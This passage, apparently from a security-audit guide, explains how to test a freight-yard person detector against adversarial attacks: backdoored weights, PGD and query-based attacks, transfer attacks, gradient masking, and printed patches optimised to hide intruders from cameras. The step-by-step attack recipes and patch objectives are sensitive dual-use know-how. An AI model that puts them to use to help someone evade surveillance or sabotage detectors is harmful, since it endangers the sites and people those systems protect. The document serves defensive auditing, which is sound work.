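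Cameras have update channels too. Moshe's *Turning Camera Surveillance on its Axis* describes software from the manufacturer Axis that manages the settings, live video and firmware of a company's cameras. Moshe's research team at Claroty reported four vulnerabilities in Axis surveillance products in 2025, and Axis responded almost immediately, according to ASIS International's *Latest Disclosure of Camera System Vulnerability*. An attacker who took over such software might be able to change the picture without accessing the detector's code, so the review should establish who can change the camera's firmware and settings.

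### Backdoors and the origin of the weights

A model can be sabotaged even if the code that loads it is sound. An attacker can plant a backdoor, which makes the model respond in a chosen way to a trigger, such as the yellow sticky note in BSI's traffic-sign example. The backdoor is stored in the model's weights, often millions of numbers that nobody can read the way they would read code.

Standard accuracy scores may not reveal the sabotage either. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of sound classification, presents a proof that monitoring overall accuracy is not enough to detect poisoned training data aimed at a rare class. An object detector can also lose a whole class with little change in mAP. If it has 80 classes and the AP of one drops from 0.60 to zero, the mAP falls by only 0.0075. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test images may not lower the mAP at all.

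The reviewer has to trace where the weights and training data came from. Crighton and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over an expired web domain from which a dataset still collects images. They also found that YOLOv7's documentation linked to training images over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the same network could alter them during download. They rated this finding low severity, although a successful attacker could change what the model learns.

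A checksum from a trustworthy source can show that the operator has the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher trained it on clean data. The freight-yard operator probably knows little about the data behind the public weights. Further training on the yard's own pictures might weaken a backdoor, but not reliably. Testers can try likely triggers, such as stickers or brightly coloured clothing, but if none works, they have ruled out only those triggers. The operator could instead train a model from scratch on data it controls, at greater cost and perhaps with lower accuracy, or accept the risk and record it in the audit report.

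### FakeFinder and SkyScan

IQT Labs, part of the American technology investor In-Q-Tel, audited a complete tool, FakeFinder, between July and September 2021. FakeFinder combines six models, all built elsewhere, to predict whether a video is a deepfake. The audit, which Brennen and Ashley describe in *AI Assurance*, covered ethics, user experience, bias and security, with advice from lawyers, designers and media specialists. Colleagues of the auditors had built the tool, so the audit was not independent.

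In the security part of the FakeFinder audit described in IQT Labs' *AI Assurance*, the team listed every software library with its version and looked for known vulnerabilities. They considered fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs, but they had no ready tool for generating varied video frames and no time to build one. One engineer found the worst flaw by reading the code. FakeFinder used the names of uploaded files without checking them, so an attacker could, without logging in, put a path in the name and overwrite the program, which the server would then reload and run. The team also reached the models and their weights through a debugging console, and an attacker could use these to prepare white-box attacks.

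The auditors also looked at data and users, and found two problems that a review limited to code would probably have missed. They believed that every fake in the training videos was a face swap, but users could not learn this from the interface or documentation. One model also wrongly flagged East Asian faces at more than six times the rate for White faces. The freight-yard auditor could similarly ask whether the detector's training pictures include people in work clothes or carrying large objects.

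The SkyScan audit also covered hardware. Chadda (2023), in *A Practitioner's Perspective*, dates its report to May 2023. Brennen credits a team member with hardware expertise for making attacks such as GPS spoofing possible. A false radio signal could make SkyScan mislabel a picture later used to train a model, so an attacker might poison the data without access to the computer.

These audits and the YOLOv7 review describe software from 2021 to 2023 and are now useful mainly for their methods. The Ultralytics and PyTorch advisories from 2025 and 2026 are newer, but each covers a single flaw. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. The researchers searched databases in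 November 2024, so their review does not cover later work. Because the term "system audit" does not yet imply an agreed method, a buyer who orders one should specify which files, libraries and devices the team will examine.

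## Testing on digital images, with and without the model weights

After the code review, the auditor knows which model and image software the freight yard runs and can start digital tests, which alter image files and feed them to the detector. One computer can try thousands of pictures overnight, while testers at the fence might manage a few dozen approaches in a day. The yard's claim concerns a printed sheet, so digital tests alone can't settle it. The auditor uses them to find the patterns the detector handles worst, then prints the most promising ones.

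### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which the German auditors used on their sign classifier. Developers train a detector by keeping the images fixed and adjusting the weights until the loss, a number that measures the detector's error, is small. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, reverse this process for detectors: they keep the weights fixed and adjust the image. The attack runs as follows:

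1. Choose a loss that shrinks as the detector's output approaches what the attacker wants.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss for every number in the image.
3. Move each number by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss, using only the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip the result, so that no number ends up further from its original value than the budget allows or outside the valid range of brightness.
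5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack succeeds or the allotted steps run out.
6. Start again from several random points within the budget and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, new image = clip(old image − step size × sign of gradient). On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Chow and colleagues used a budget of 0.031, a step size of 0.008 and ten steps. The budget and step size are about 8 and 2 of the 255 brightness levels, so a pixel value can reach its limit in four steps, and the remaining six can correct its direction. Chow and colleagues started only from the unaltered image. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend trying random starts at least once and note that ten or more have worked well.

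To build a patch, the tester changes only the pixels inside it and drops the limit on brightness changes.

### A linear example

Suppose a simplified detector takes a colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels, which contains 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 numbers between 0 and 1. Its raw score for "person", the logit, is a weighted sum of these numbers. The gradient for each number has an average size of 0.0001, with some positive and some negative. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 moves every number by the full amount in the harmful direction and lowers the logit by

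1,228,800 × 0.0001 × 8/255 ≈ 3.9.

The attack lowers the logit from about 2.0 (a confidence of 0.88) to about −1.9 (a confidence of 0.13). If all the gradients are the same size, random changes of 8/255 typically move the logit by only about 0.0035.

The choice of budget can decide the result. The detector's confidence is 0.52 at 4/255 and 0.40 at 5/255, so with a threshold of 0.5, an auditor who tested only 4/255 would report that the detector still finds the person.

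A patch of 40 by 40 pixels contains 4,800 numbers. Even if each could change by a full 1, the logit would fall by at most 0.48, and the confidence would fall no lower than 0.82. Patches that work must therefore exploit places where the gradient is much larger than average, or a real network's nonlinearity. Nonlinearity is also why the attack takes repeated steps. In the linear example, one step of 8/255 has the same effect as four steps of 2/255, but in a real network the gradient changes as the image changes.

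### Losses for hiding, inventing and mislabelling

An attacker can either minimise the loss for a wanted output or maximise the loss for the original output. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) calls the first attack targeted and the second untargeted. The original output can be the detector's own prediction, so the tester doesn't need hand-drawn boxes. Chow and colleagues reuse the detector's training loss but change which objects it treats as correct.

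| Attacker's goal | List of objects given to the loss | What the attack does with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | An empty list | Minimises it |
| Invent | The detector's original output | Maximises it |
| Mislabel | The original boxes with wrong labels | Minimises it |

The training loss of the YOLOv3 detector adds up errors in objectness, position and class. If the list of target objects is empty, the position and class terms disappear, leaving a penalty of −ln(1 − C) for each candidate box with objectness score C. A box with a score of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss and a box with a score of 0.1 adds 0.11, so the attack acts most strongly on the boxes that the detector is most confident contain an object.

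For the inventing attack, maximising the whole loss also rewards errors on real objects. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), uses the gradient of the objectness part instead. Neither version lets the attacker choose which object appears. To make the yard's detector report a person on empty ground, an attacker must pick candidate boxes there and raise their "person" scores. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) points out that existing mislabelling attacks can't do this because they need an object the detector has already found.

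Chow and colleagues tried two kinds of wrong label, the second most likely class and the least likely one. On a YOLOv3 model tested with PASCAL VOC photographs, the first cut mAP from 83.43% to 4.58% and the second cut it to 1.73%. The hiding attack cut it to 0.31% and the inventing attack to 1.41%. The hiding attack also cut the mAP of another detector, SSD512, from 79.83% to 9.90%.

Chow and colleagues also computed a single universal alteration for each detector, for use on any picture. This took eight hours for one YOLOv3 model. Adding the alteration to a new picture took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds to compute a fresh hiding attack. The universal alteration was weaker and left SSD512 with an mAP of 46.17%. Building it required the detector's weights, so an audit report should count the attack as white-box, although Chow and colleagues call it black-box because applying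 it needs no access to the detector.

### Why candidate boxes make hiding harder

An attack on a classifier has to change one label. A detector usually has hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes that overlap a single object, and a hiding attack has to defeat all of them at once, according to *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019). Suppose three boxes on the intruder score 0.88, 0.81 and 0.76. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) normally keeps only the first. If the attack lowers only that box's score, to 0.10, NMS keeps the second box and the alarm still sounds.

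Two-stage detectors also have spare candidate regions. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) notes that attacking only some of the proposed regions may fail because the detector picks a new set in the next round of optimisation, so its method attacks the regions densely.

The tester can compute the loss from the highest-scoring box or from every box on the object. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* found problems with both choices when optimising a patch's position as well as its pattern. The highest-scoring box kept changing, which made the search unstable. Most of the other boxes fit the object poorly and pulled the patch towards worse positions. Both problems matter less when the patch's position is fixed, so the tester can then run both losses.

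An inventing attack is easier when there are many candidates, because only one has to score above the threshold. Detectors without NMS also score many candidates, so the tester should compute the loss on the scores that the installed version uses. With or without NMS, an attack meant to hide an object succeeds when no correct box for that object remains in the final output.

### Checking that the attack works

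A failed attack may mean that the detector is robust or that the tester made a mistake. Two implementations of the same attack can produce very different results. On COCO photographs, Chow and colleagues' hiding attack cut the mAP of a YOLOv3 model from 54.89% to 0.51%. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the attack for other software and ran it on a YOLOv3 model with the same number of steps and a slightly larger perturbation budget (10/255), but the mAP fell only from 52.8% to 32.1%.

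Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may differ from those in the original papers. They used different weights and photographs, and perhaps a different step size. I suspect part of the gap arises because mAP can stay the same when confidence scores fall but keep their order. The freight-yard auditor should instead count the people the detector misses at the yard's own threshold.

Carlini and colleagues compiled checks for tests of this kind. They wrote mainly about classifiers, but these checks carry over to detectors:

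- **Budget.** Success should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%. With a budget of half the brightness scale, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, where there is nobody left to find. A hiding attack that fails even then is faulty.
- **Steps.** More steps should never help the defender. If doubling them still raises the success rate, the attack has not finished. At a budget of 8/255, attacks on common image classifiers generally need up to 100 or 1,000 steps, so a test with ten steps is weak evidence of robustness.
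- **Access.** A white-box attack should do better than one that uses less information, and on nearly every picture.
- **Losses.** Lowering the score for "person" and raising the score for another class can succeed on different pictures, so the tester should try both.

The tester should also combine the results picture by picture, counting a success wherever at least one attack works. If one loss hides the person in 30 of 100 pictures and another in 25, the combined total may be anywhere from 30 to 55. This total applies to an attacker who can edit each picture separately. It would overstate the threat from the yard's intruder, who carries a single sheet and can't change its pattern between frames.

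*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports five such checks on an image classifier trained to resist attacks:

| Expected result | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Many steps beat one step | 44.83% after 40 steps, 76.81% after one |
| White-box beats transfer | 44.83% white-box, 70.13% by transfer |
| An attack with no effective limit always succeeds | 0% |
| A larger budget helps the attacker | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |
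| Random search adds nothing | No new errors among 100,000 random points around each image that had survived |

The classifier passed all five checks, but a stronger combination of attacks cut its accuracy to 39.43%, over five points below the result with 40 steps. The checks can expose a badly faulty attack, but they don't prove that the tester has found the worst case. Carlini and colleagues say their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it mechanically.

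### Gradient masking

Sometimes the attack fails because the gradient is useless, even though harmful alterations exist, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the yard's software rounds every brightness level to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the picture to the detector. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD stays where it started, and the tester records no successes. Yet a change of about eight levels can move a pixel to the next multiple of 16, which changes the detector's input by about twice that amount.

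Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences for classifiers that claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven of them relied on this effect. They broke six completely and one partially, without exceeding the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. They describe three causes and a remedy for each:

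- An operation such as rounding can make the gradient wrong or non-existent. The attacker runs the real operation when computing the output but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For mild rounding, the approximation can simply treat the output as equal to the input.
- Random changes inside the defence make each gradient unreliable, and the attacker averages over many random draws.
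- Very long chains of computation can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the search avoids the troublesome part.

Masking can also arise by accident. A developer who compresses a model to whole-number weights so it can run on a small computer may leave it without usable gradients. The freight-yard auditor can compute gradients on the uncompressed model and then try the resulting patterns on the installed one. Deliberate defences call for adaptive attacks, which a later section covers.

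When an attack that doesn't use gradients outperforms projected gradient descent (PGD), gradient masking is a likely reason, and the tester has to fix the white-box attack before reporting a result.

### Attacks that use only the output

An attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient if the detector returns confidence scores. In the finite-difference method, the attacker raises one colour value of one pixel slightly, then lowers it slightly, and compares the two scores. Repeating this for every colour value in a 640-by-640 image takes about 2.5 million queries. At ten queries a second, a single step of PGD would take 68 hours.

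Attackers therefore try to use fewer queries. In natural evolution strategies (NES), they try a few dozen random changes to the whole pattern and move it towards those that lowered the score most. They can also search over fewer variables than there are pixels. *ColorFD* (2026) uses finite differences to guide a physical attack on detectors for aerial and satellite images.

An attacker learns less from a system that returns only a label. The Boundary Attack, which Carlini and colleagues recommend for this case, starts with a picture that already fools the model and moves it towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. It can find alterations about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries. An intruder at the freight yard learns only whether the alarm sounds, and has to walk up to the fence for each query.

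Researchers disagree about how many queries a test should allow. Nguyen and colleagues set the limit at ten, because a defender may notice the thousands of queries that some published attacks need. Carlini and colleagues consider more than 100,000 queries normal for a black-box attack. Either figure could suit an audit, depending on the attacker's access to the system. Ten is reasonable for an intruder who has to practice at the site, but someone who buys the same camera system can query it at home for weeks.

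Nguyen and colleagues also applied the limit of ten to white-box attacks, where it makes less sense because an attacker who has the weights can compute another thousand steps without anyone noticing. They rated the patch attack DPatch ineffective after it cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 6.37%, but they note that its developers designed it for at least 1,000 steps.

### PatchBandit, a patch attack with few queries

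*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, an attack that uses only the detector's scores. In each round, the attack chooses a position for the patch, favouring positions that have worked well, and improves the patch's pattern with NES. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

An attempt succeeds if the highest score for the picture's original top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. This test is stricter than a product with a threshold of 0.5 would need. The definition also counts mislabelling as success, such as when the patch makes the model label a boat as a cat.

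| Detector | Success, growing patch | Median share of the picture | Success, fixed patch of 80 pixels | Success, fixed patch of 160 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.32% | 48.2% | 71.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.92% | 66.2% | 79.6% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.32% | 36.0% | 55.4% |

The fixed patches cover 3.70% and 14.79% of the picture, which implies pictures of about 416 by 416 pixels. The median patch on YOLOv5 would then be about 120 pixels wide, large enough to cover many objects completely. The comparisons don't include a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place, so it's unclear how many of these successes depend on the pattern. An auditor repeating the attack should add that control.

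The number of queries is also uncertain. For the same YOLOv5 setting, one table gives a median of 1,079 and another gives 49. For Faster R-CNN the two figures are 177 and 8. Both pairs differ by a factor of about 22, so the smaller figures may count rounds of the search, with about 22 queries in each. MohajerAnsari and colleagues say their attack needs over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier one that used 110,000. With a median of 1,079, it would need about a hundred times fewer.

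Another column, labelled the drop in confidence, shows 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, although an attack counts as a success only if confidence drops by at least 0.25. The success rates are good evidence that an attacker without gradients can defeat common detectors on digital images, but the query counts are too doubtful to use for deciding how many queries an audit should allow.

### Transfer attacks

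An attacker who can't query the target at all can still build the alteration on a surrogate model. This often works because models trained on similar tasks tend to share weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to choose a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, or to attack several surrogates at once. For the freight yard, the obvious surrogate is the model with the public weights.

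The backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, seems to strongly affect how well attacks transfer. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), attacks transferred between models with ResNet backbones of different depths, but less well between a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet backbone and one with a Swin transformer. Nguyen and colleagues found that a shared backbone generally helped, but not reliably. Against DETR, attacks made with a surrogate that had the same ResNet-50 backbone lowered mAP by 7.37%, while attacks made with a YOLOv3 model, which had a different backbone, lowered it by 8.17%.

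These figures come from their test of 49 surrogate-victim pairs, in which seven detectors served in turn as surrogate and victim on 500 COCO photographs. The attack, EBAD, builds an alteration on surrogates and adjusts it using the victim's outputs. It had a budget of 10/255 and at most ten queries. A separate test on 5,000 photographs measured the effect of random noise of the same size.

| Victim | Drop in mAP, own weights | Mean drop, six other surrogates | Drop from random noise |
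|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.4% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| RetinaNet | 27.4% | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 22.8% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| FCOS | 18.3% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| GLIP | 14.9% | 4.6% | 3.3% to 4.1%, by version |
| DETR | 8.0% | 7.9% | 5.5% |

The transfer attacks were weak, doing less than twice the damage of random noise, but attackers can strengthen them by building the alterations on more surrogates. When Nguyen and colleagues used four varied surrogates together, the drop for DETR reached 25.5%, compared with 16.6% for two. More recent detectors lost less. One version of Grounding DINO, trained on both images and text, lost only 6.1% to the four surrogates.

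Losses were largest for small objects, defined here as those with an area below 1,024 pixels. RTMDet-L, another recent detector, lost 23.3% on small objects and 8.3% on large ones. With the proportions assumed earlier for the freight yard, a person less than about 60 pixels tall would count as small, so the auditor should test the distant bands separately.

EBAD also fails two of the checks described above. In three of four comparisons, it lowered mAP less with ten queries than with one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its method reduces the changes from 10 levels to about 5 as it proceeds. Attacks computed on two surrogate models also did slightly more damage to DETR than the attack computed with DETR's own weights. The differences are small and the sample is only 500 pictures, but a white-box attack that had run to completion should have done clearly more damage. Nguyen and colleagues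 take DETR's low figure as a sign of relative robustness, although a weak attack could have produced it.

Other work suggests that attackers can improve their results by choosing the surrogate carefully. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image models on adversarial examples and found that they were consistently better surrogates than ordinary models. Patches also appear to transfer better than faint alterations. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports that patches transferred between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions, and that they were more effective on the INRIA photographs, which have simple backgrounds, than on COCO.

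Results on how well attacks transfer between models are hard to compare. Even for classifiers, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found no standard criteria for evaluating them, so it reran the attacks under identical conditions. A later section covers transfer to commercial cars, which raises further questions about the whole vehicle.

### Should the auditor have the weights?

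Operators may object that real attackers lack the fine-tuned weights, so a white-box test measures an attack that will never happen. Nguyen and colleagues' results give this objection some support. In their white-box tests, DETR lost 8.0% of its mAP and the smaller YOLOv3 lost 43.4%, so an operator relying on those tests would choose DETR. But when attackers used a surrogate model, YOLOv3 lost an average of 4.4% and DETR lost 7.9%. A white-box test could therefore lead an operator to replace a detector that is harder for outsiders to attack.

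I don't think this is a good reason to withhold the weights. The ranking by transfer depends on which surrogates the testers tried, and an attacker may later find a better one. Carlini and colleagues argue that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. If the auditor does a thorough white-box search with the right budget and finds nothing, the operator has some protection against surrogates that nobody has tried yet. Without the weights, the auditor also can't check whether white-box attacks beat black-box ones.

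Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, as long as the defender can replace it easily and an attacker can't extract it through queries. Unlike passwords, detector weights don't meet either condition very well, since retraining takes time, the new model may share the old one's weaknesses, and every answer to a query gives an attacker some information about the model. Keeping the weights secret still has some value at the freight yard, where an intruder can rehearse only a few times, but the operator shouldn't count on it for the whole life of the system.

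A stronger objection to sharing the weights is that every copy can leak. If an auditor loses a laptop containing them, an outsider could gain the insider access that the audit's scope excluded. The auditor can reduce this risk by running the attacks on the operator's computer and taking away only the results.

The operator may still refuse access to the model weights, for instance because the supplier's contract forbids it. The auditor can then use the public weights, several other surrogate models and many queries to an offline copy of the product. The audit report should state that the white-box test is missing and give the number of queries. How much a white-box success should count against deployment is a separate decision, to be made at the end of the audit.

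### Open-source tools

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source Python library with attacks on both detectors and classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues took their version of DPatch from ART and their detectors and pretrained weights from version 3.3.0 of MMDetection, a library that provides many models in a common format but no attacks. Chow and colleagues and the PatchBandit team have published their own code. CleverHans and Foolbox, which Carlini and colleagues mentioned in 2019, are mainly for testing classifiers, so a tester would have to write the detector losses.

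Research code quickly goes out of date. Nguyen and colleagues had to leave out several attacks because the code was outdated or unmaintained, or because its developers had not specified the setup. MMDetection 3.3.0 dates from January 2024 and may need older versions of other libraries. Before relying on any of these tools, the auditor should check when it was last released, whether anyone still answers bug reports, and whether it can load the installed detector.

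To check the tool, the auditor should then run it on an undefended public YOLOv3 model with Chow and colleagues' settings. The hiding attack should remove nearly all the model's detections. If it doesn't, the tool or its configuration is probably at fault, and a failed attack on the yard's own detector would be very weak evidence that the detector is robust.

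## Testing with printed patches and real cameras

The digital tests produce a few patterns that hide people in stored pictures. The freight-yard auditor then prints these patterns, sends people up to the fence with them and records whether the alarm sounds. Many patterns that work on a computer fail in this test. Sometimes they fail because the detector resists them, but often the printer or camera has distorted the pattern, and a better-prepared intruder could correct for that.

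### What happens to a pattern on its way to the detector

Wu (2019) pointed out that researchers often tried physical attacks only in digital simulations or against simple classifiers.

A printed patch looks duller than its digital file because ordinary inks can't reproduce some of the pure, bright reds and greens that a screen can show. The camera changes the colours again when it adjusts its exposure and white balance.

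The farther the patch is from the camera, the less of its detail reaches the detector. Suppose the yard's camera has a 60-degree field of view and the software shrinks its pictures to 640 pixels wide. The 40 cm sheet then spans about 44 pixels at 5 m, 22 at 10 m and 11 at 20 m. If the pattern is a grid of 300 by 300 coloured squares, each pixel at 10 m blends roughly 180 of them. Neighbouring red and green squares merge into brown, and any effect that depended on the contrast between them disappears.

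A printed patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide. Sunlight can cause glare on glossy paper, and the arm of the person carrying the patch can cast a shadow across the pattern. Someone who walks sideways across the view at 1.4 m per second moves 2.8 cm during an exposure of 1/50 of a second, which blurs finer detail. Walking straight towards the camera causes much less blur.

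Video compression discards more information, because common formats store colour at a lower resolution than brightness and drop fine detail when the picture changes quickly. The effect on the test depends on where the detector runs. Software inside the camera may receive the picture before compression, while a computer elsewhere on the network receives it afterwards. Testers who run a detector on saved video may therefore be using worse pictures than the installed system does.

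An engineer at the American company Two Six Technologies tried to hide a person from a detection model using duct tape. The tape came in seven colours, so the design could not include a colour that was impossible to reproduce. A program simulated two-inch squares of tape on a person's body and kept adding the most influential squares until the model no longer detected the person. The design failed on a real body. Every square had faced the camera in the simulation, but real tape follows the body's curves, and the shadows and lighting also differed.

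### The patch objective

Testers can prepare a pattern for such changes by including them in the optimisation. An ordinary digital attack lowers the detector's score in one picture. With expectation over transformation (EOT), the tester lowers the average score over many random versions of the scene. A typical objective for a hiding patch is to find the pattern p that minimises

E[S(x, t(p))] + a × N(p) + b × V(p).

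Here x is a picture of the scene, and t is a random change to the patch, such as a new position, size, tilt or brightness. S is the highest "person" confidence among the candidate boxes on the person with the patch. E is the average over the pictures and the changes. There are too many combinations to try them all, so at each step the program draws perhaps 32 at random, averages their gradients, adjusts the pattern slightly and draws again.

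The range of transformations used during optimisation determines what the pattern can tolerate. If the tester never tilts the patch by more than 10 degrees during optimisation, it may well fail at 30. The GRAPHITE attack on traffic signs also weakened when Hamon and Junklewitz changed the transformations. For the freight yard, the tester can measure the actual ranges from a day of ordinary video.

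N(p) is the non-printability score. The tester prints a colour chart and measures the results to make a list of printable colours. The program then adds up the distance from each pixel in the pattern to the nearest colour on the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, pure red has the values (1, 0, 0). If the nearest printable colour is (0.80, 0.15, 0.15), a pure red pixel adds about 0.29 to the score.

V(p), the total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. A row of eight pixels that alternates between black and white scores 7, one for each change. A row of four black pixels followed by four white ones has the same amount of each colour but scores 1. The penalty therefore favours broad areas of colour, which survive distance, blur and compression better than fine speckle.

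If the weights a and b are too small, the pattern works only on the computer. If they are too large, it is smooth and printable but has no effect on the detector.

#### Two variations from 2026

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* presents TriPatch, an attack that uses the average confidence of the "person" boxes above a threshold instead of the highest. The average can favour a pattern that leaves a detection over one that leaves none. Three boxes with scores of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.30 have a lower average than three boxes at 0.48, but at a detection threshold of 0.5 only the first set contains a detection.

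TriPatch also penalises overlap between confident boxes, and removing this penalty weakened the attack in the researchers' tests. The paper explains that the penalty helps non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove the boxes, but the formula seems to work against that, because minimising it pushes boxes apart and NMS keeps boxes that don't overlap. The penalty probably helps because it also multiplies the two boxes' scores, so minimising it lowers both.

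To make the patch printable, TriPatch pulls the average colour value towards 0.5, requires a minimum amount of variation and smooths the pattern. It has no list of printable colours. A patch that is half pure red and half pure cyan averages exactly 0.5, but an ordinary printer may not be able to reproduce either colour.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* describes AdvAD, which optimises one patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and continually adjusts the weight given to each. During training, it also blanks out random squares of the patch so that the effect doesn't depend on one small area. This should help when a hand or a fold covers part of the sheet. Smoothing the patch with a total-variation term made the attack stronger, although smoothing usually weakens attacks in digital tests. The mAP of Faster R-CNN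 under attack was 29.27% with the term and 37.81% without it.

#### An objective for the whole approach

The freight-yard alarm sounds if the detector finds a person in any of the ten distance bands, but averaging scores over single pictures does not account for this rule. Suppose one pattern leaves a score of 0.20 in nine bands and 0.90 in the tenth, while another leaves 0.45 in all ten. The averages are 0.27 and 0.45, so the optimiser selects the first pattern. With a threshold of 0.5, however, only the first pattern sets off the alarm, and it does so on every approach because of its score in the tenth band.

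To find the strongest attack on this installation, a tester should treat a whole simulated approach as one sample and minimise the highest score in any band. A tester who uses only the standard objective could find no working sheet and pass a system that a printed sheet optimised slightly differently would defeat.

### Screening in simulation

Staged approaches are slow, so testers first try the patterns in a 3D simulator that models people, objects, sunlight and a camera. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors this way in more than 8,000 evaluations. It used CARLA, a driving simulator, with more than ten environments and over 40 vehicles and 40 pedestrians.

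The main advantage of rendered scenes is that tests can be repeated exactly. Outdoors, the sun moves and the carrier holds the sheet a little differently each time, so conditions are never quite the same for two patterns. Lian and colleagues rendered the same scene from the same camera position with each pattern in turn, and could then change only the weather, the distance or the angle. They also compared each attack with two baselines, the unaltered object and the object with random noise.

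They calculate "attack success rate" by dividing the detector's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered scenes and subtracting the result from 1, so it is not the share of attempts that succeed. If recall falls from 80% to 60%, the success rate is 25%. If random noise alone lowers recall to 72%, noise accounts for 10 of those 25 percentage points. For physical attacks, they favour recall over precision-based scores. This suits hiding attacks because recall counts missed objects and ignores false alarms.

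Lian and colleagues loaded the patterns into the CARLA simulator as digital textures, without printing them, and took the pictures with a virtual camera. They used simulation partly because the losses between the digital and physical versions of a pattern are often uncontrollable and unpredictable. An auditor needs to know how large those losses are at a particular site, which can't be measured in a simulator that removes them.

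Simulation is therefore better for choosing which patterns to print than for deciding whether the system passes. The auditor can check the simulator by staging a few approaches without a sheet and comparing the detector's scores with those for the same approaches in the simulated yard. If ordinary walkers score 0.9 at the fence and 0.6 in the simulation, the simulator will make patches look too effective. It's also worth printing one or two patterns that failed in the simulator, in case they work in reality.

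### Printing and filming

The physical test then runs as follows:

1. Print each pattern at the size the scope allows, on the material the assumed attacker would use. Write on the back whether the tester built it with the public or the fine-tuned weights.
2. Hold the print flat and still in front of the installed camera, at close range and in even light. If a pattern that worked on the computer fails even here, the colours or the camera settings are probably to blame. Measure how the colours came out, correct the list of printable colours and optimise again.
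3. Have people carry the surviving sheets up to the fence across a grid of conditions, with the controls described below.
4. Pick the most effective sheet from these preliminary runs and fix the choice in writing.
5. Run new approaches with that sheet, and count only these towards the acceptance criterion.

The material can matter as much as the pattern. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* covers both posters and clothes, which behave differently because a poster stays flat while a shirt folds as its wearer walks. The freight-yard scope says "printed sheet", so the testers should mount it on stiff card, which is the easiest version for an intruder to hold flat. The sheet is close in size to an early patch of around 40 by 40 cm that Thys (2019) described in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, which said such an attack could undermine break-in prevention.

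Testers have to use the installed camera, with its everyday exposure, compression and software, because a phone held next to it has a different lens and processes colour differently. They should save the detector's scores as well as the alarms. If two patches both fail to prevent an alarm, but one lowers the highest score from 0.95 to 0.90 and the other lowers it to 0.52, a little more work on the second might produce a successful attack.

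A grid for the invented yard might look like this:

| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Distance | All ten bands, which every approach crosses |
| Angle of the sheet | Towards the camera, 30 degrees left, 30 degrees right |
| Light | Low sun, high sun, overcast |
| Carrier | Four people of different heights, in different clothes |

This gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 approaches for each sheet. One adversarial sheet and four controls need 180 approaches, or five days at 36 a day. The tester should mix the sheets within each lighting period. If all the adversarial runs are at dusk and all the control runs are at noon, the tester can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the light. Carriers shouldn't know which sheet the tester expects to work, because they may hold it more carefully.

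The final runs have to be new because the best of many preliminary results is partly luck. Suppose the auditor tries 20 sheets ten times each, and each sheet has a 10% chance of getting past the alarm on any approach. There is about a 77% chance that at least one sheet will succeed three or more times. Reporting that sheet's success rate as 30% or higher would make the system look far weaker than it is. A later section covers how many final runs the auditor needs.

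### Controls

A sheet hides part of the person whatever the tester prints on it. To find out what the pattern adds, the testers repeat the approaches with no sheet and with other sheets of exactly the same size. Here are some invented results for the yard:

| What the person carries | Approaches without an alarm, out of 36 | What the control checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Whether the system works at all |
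| A blank sheet | 2 | The effect of covering the body |
| A random pattern in the same colours | 4 | The effect of any busy, colourful surface |
| An ordinary photograph | 3 | The effect of carrying any picture |
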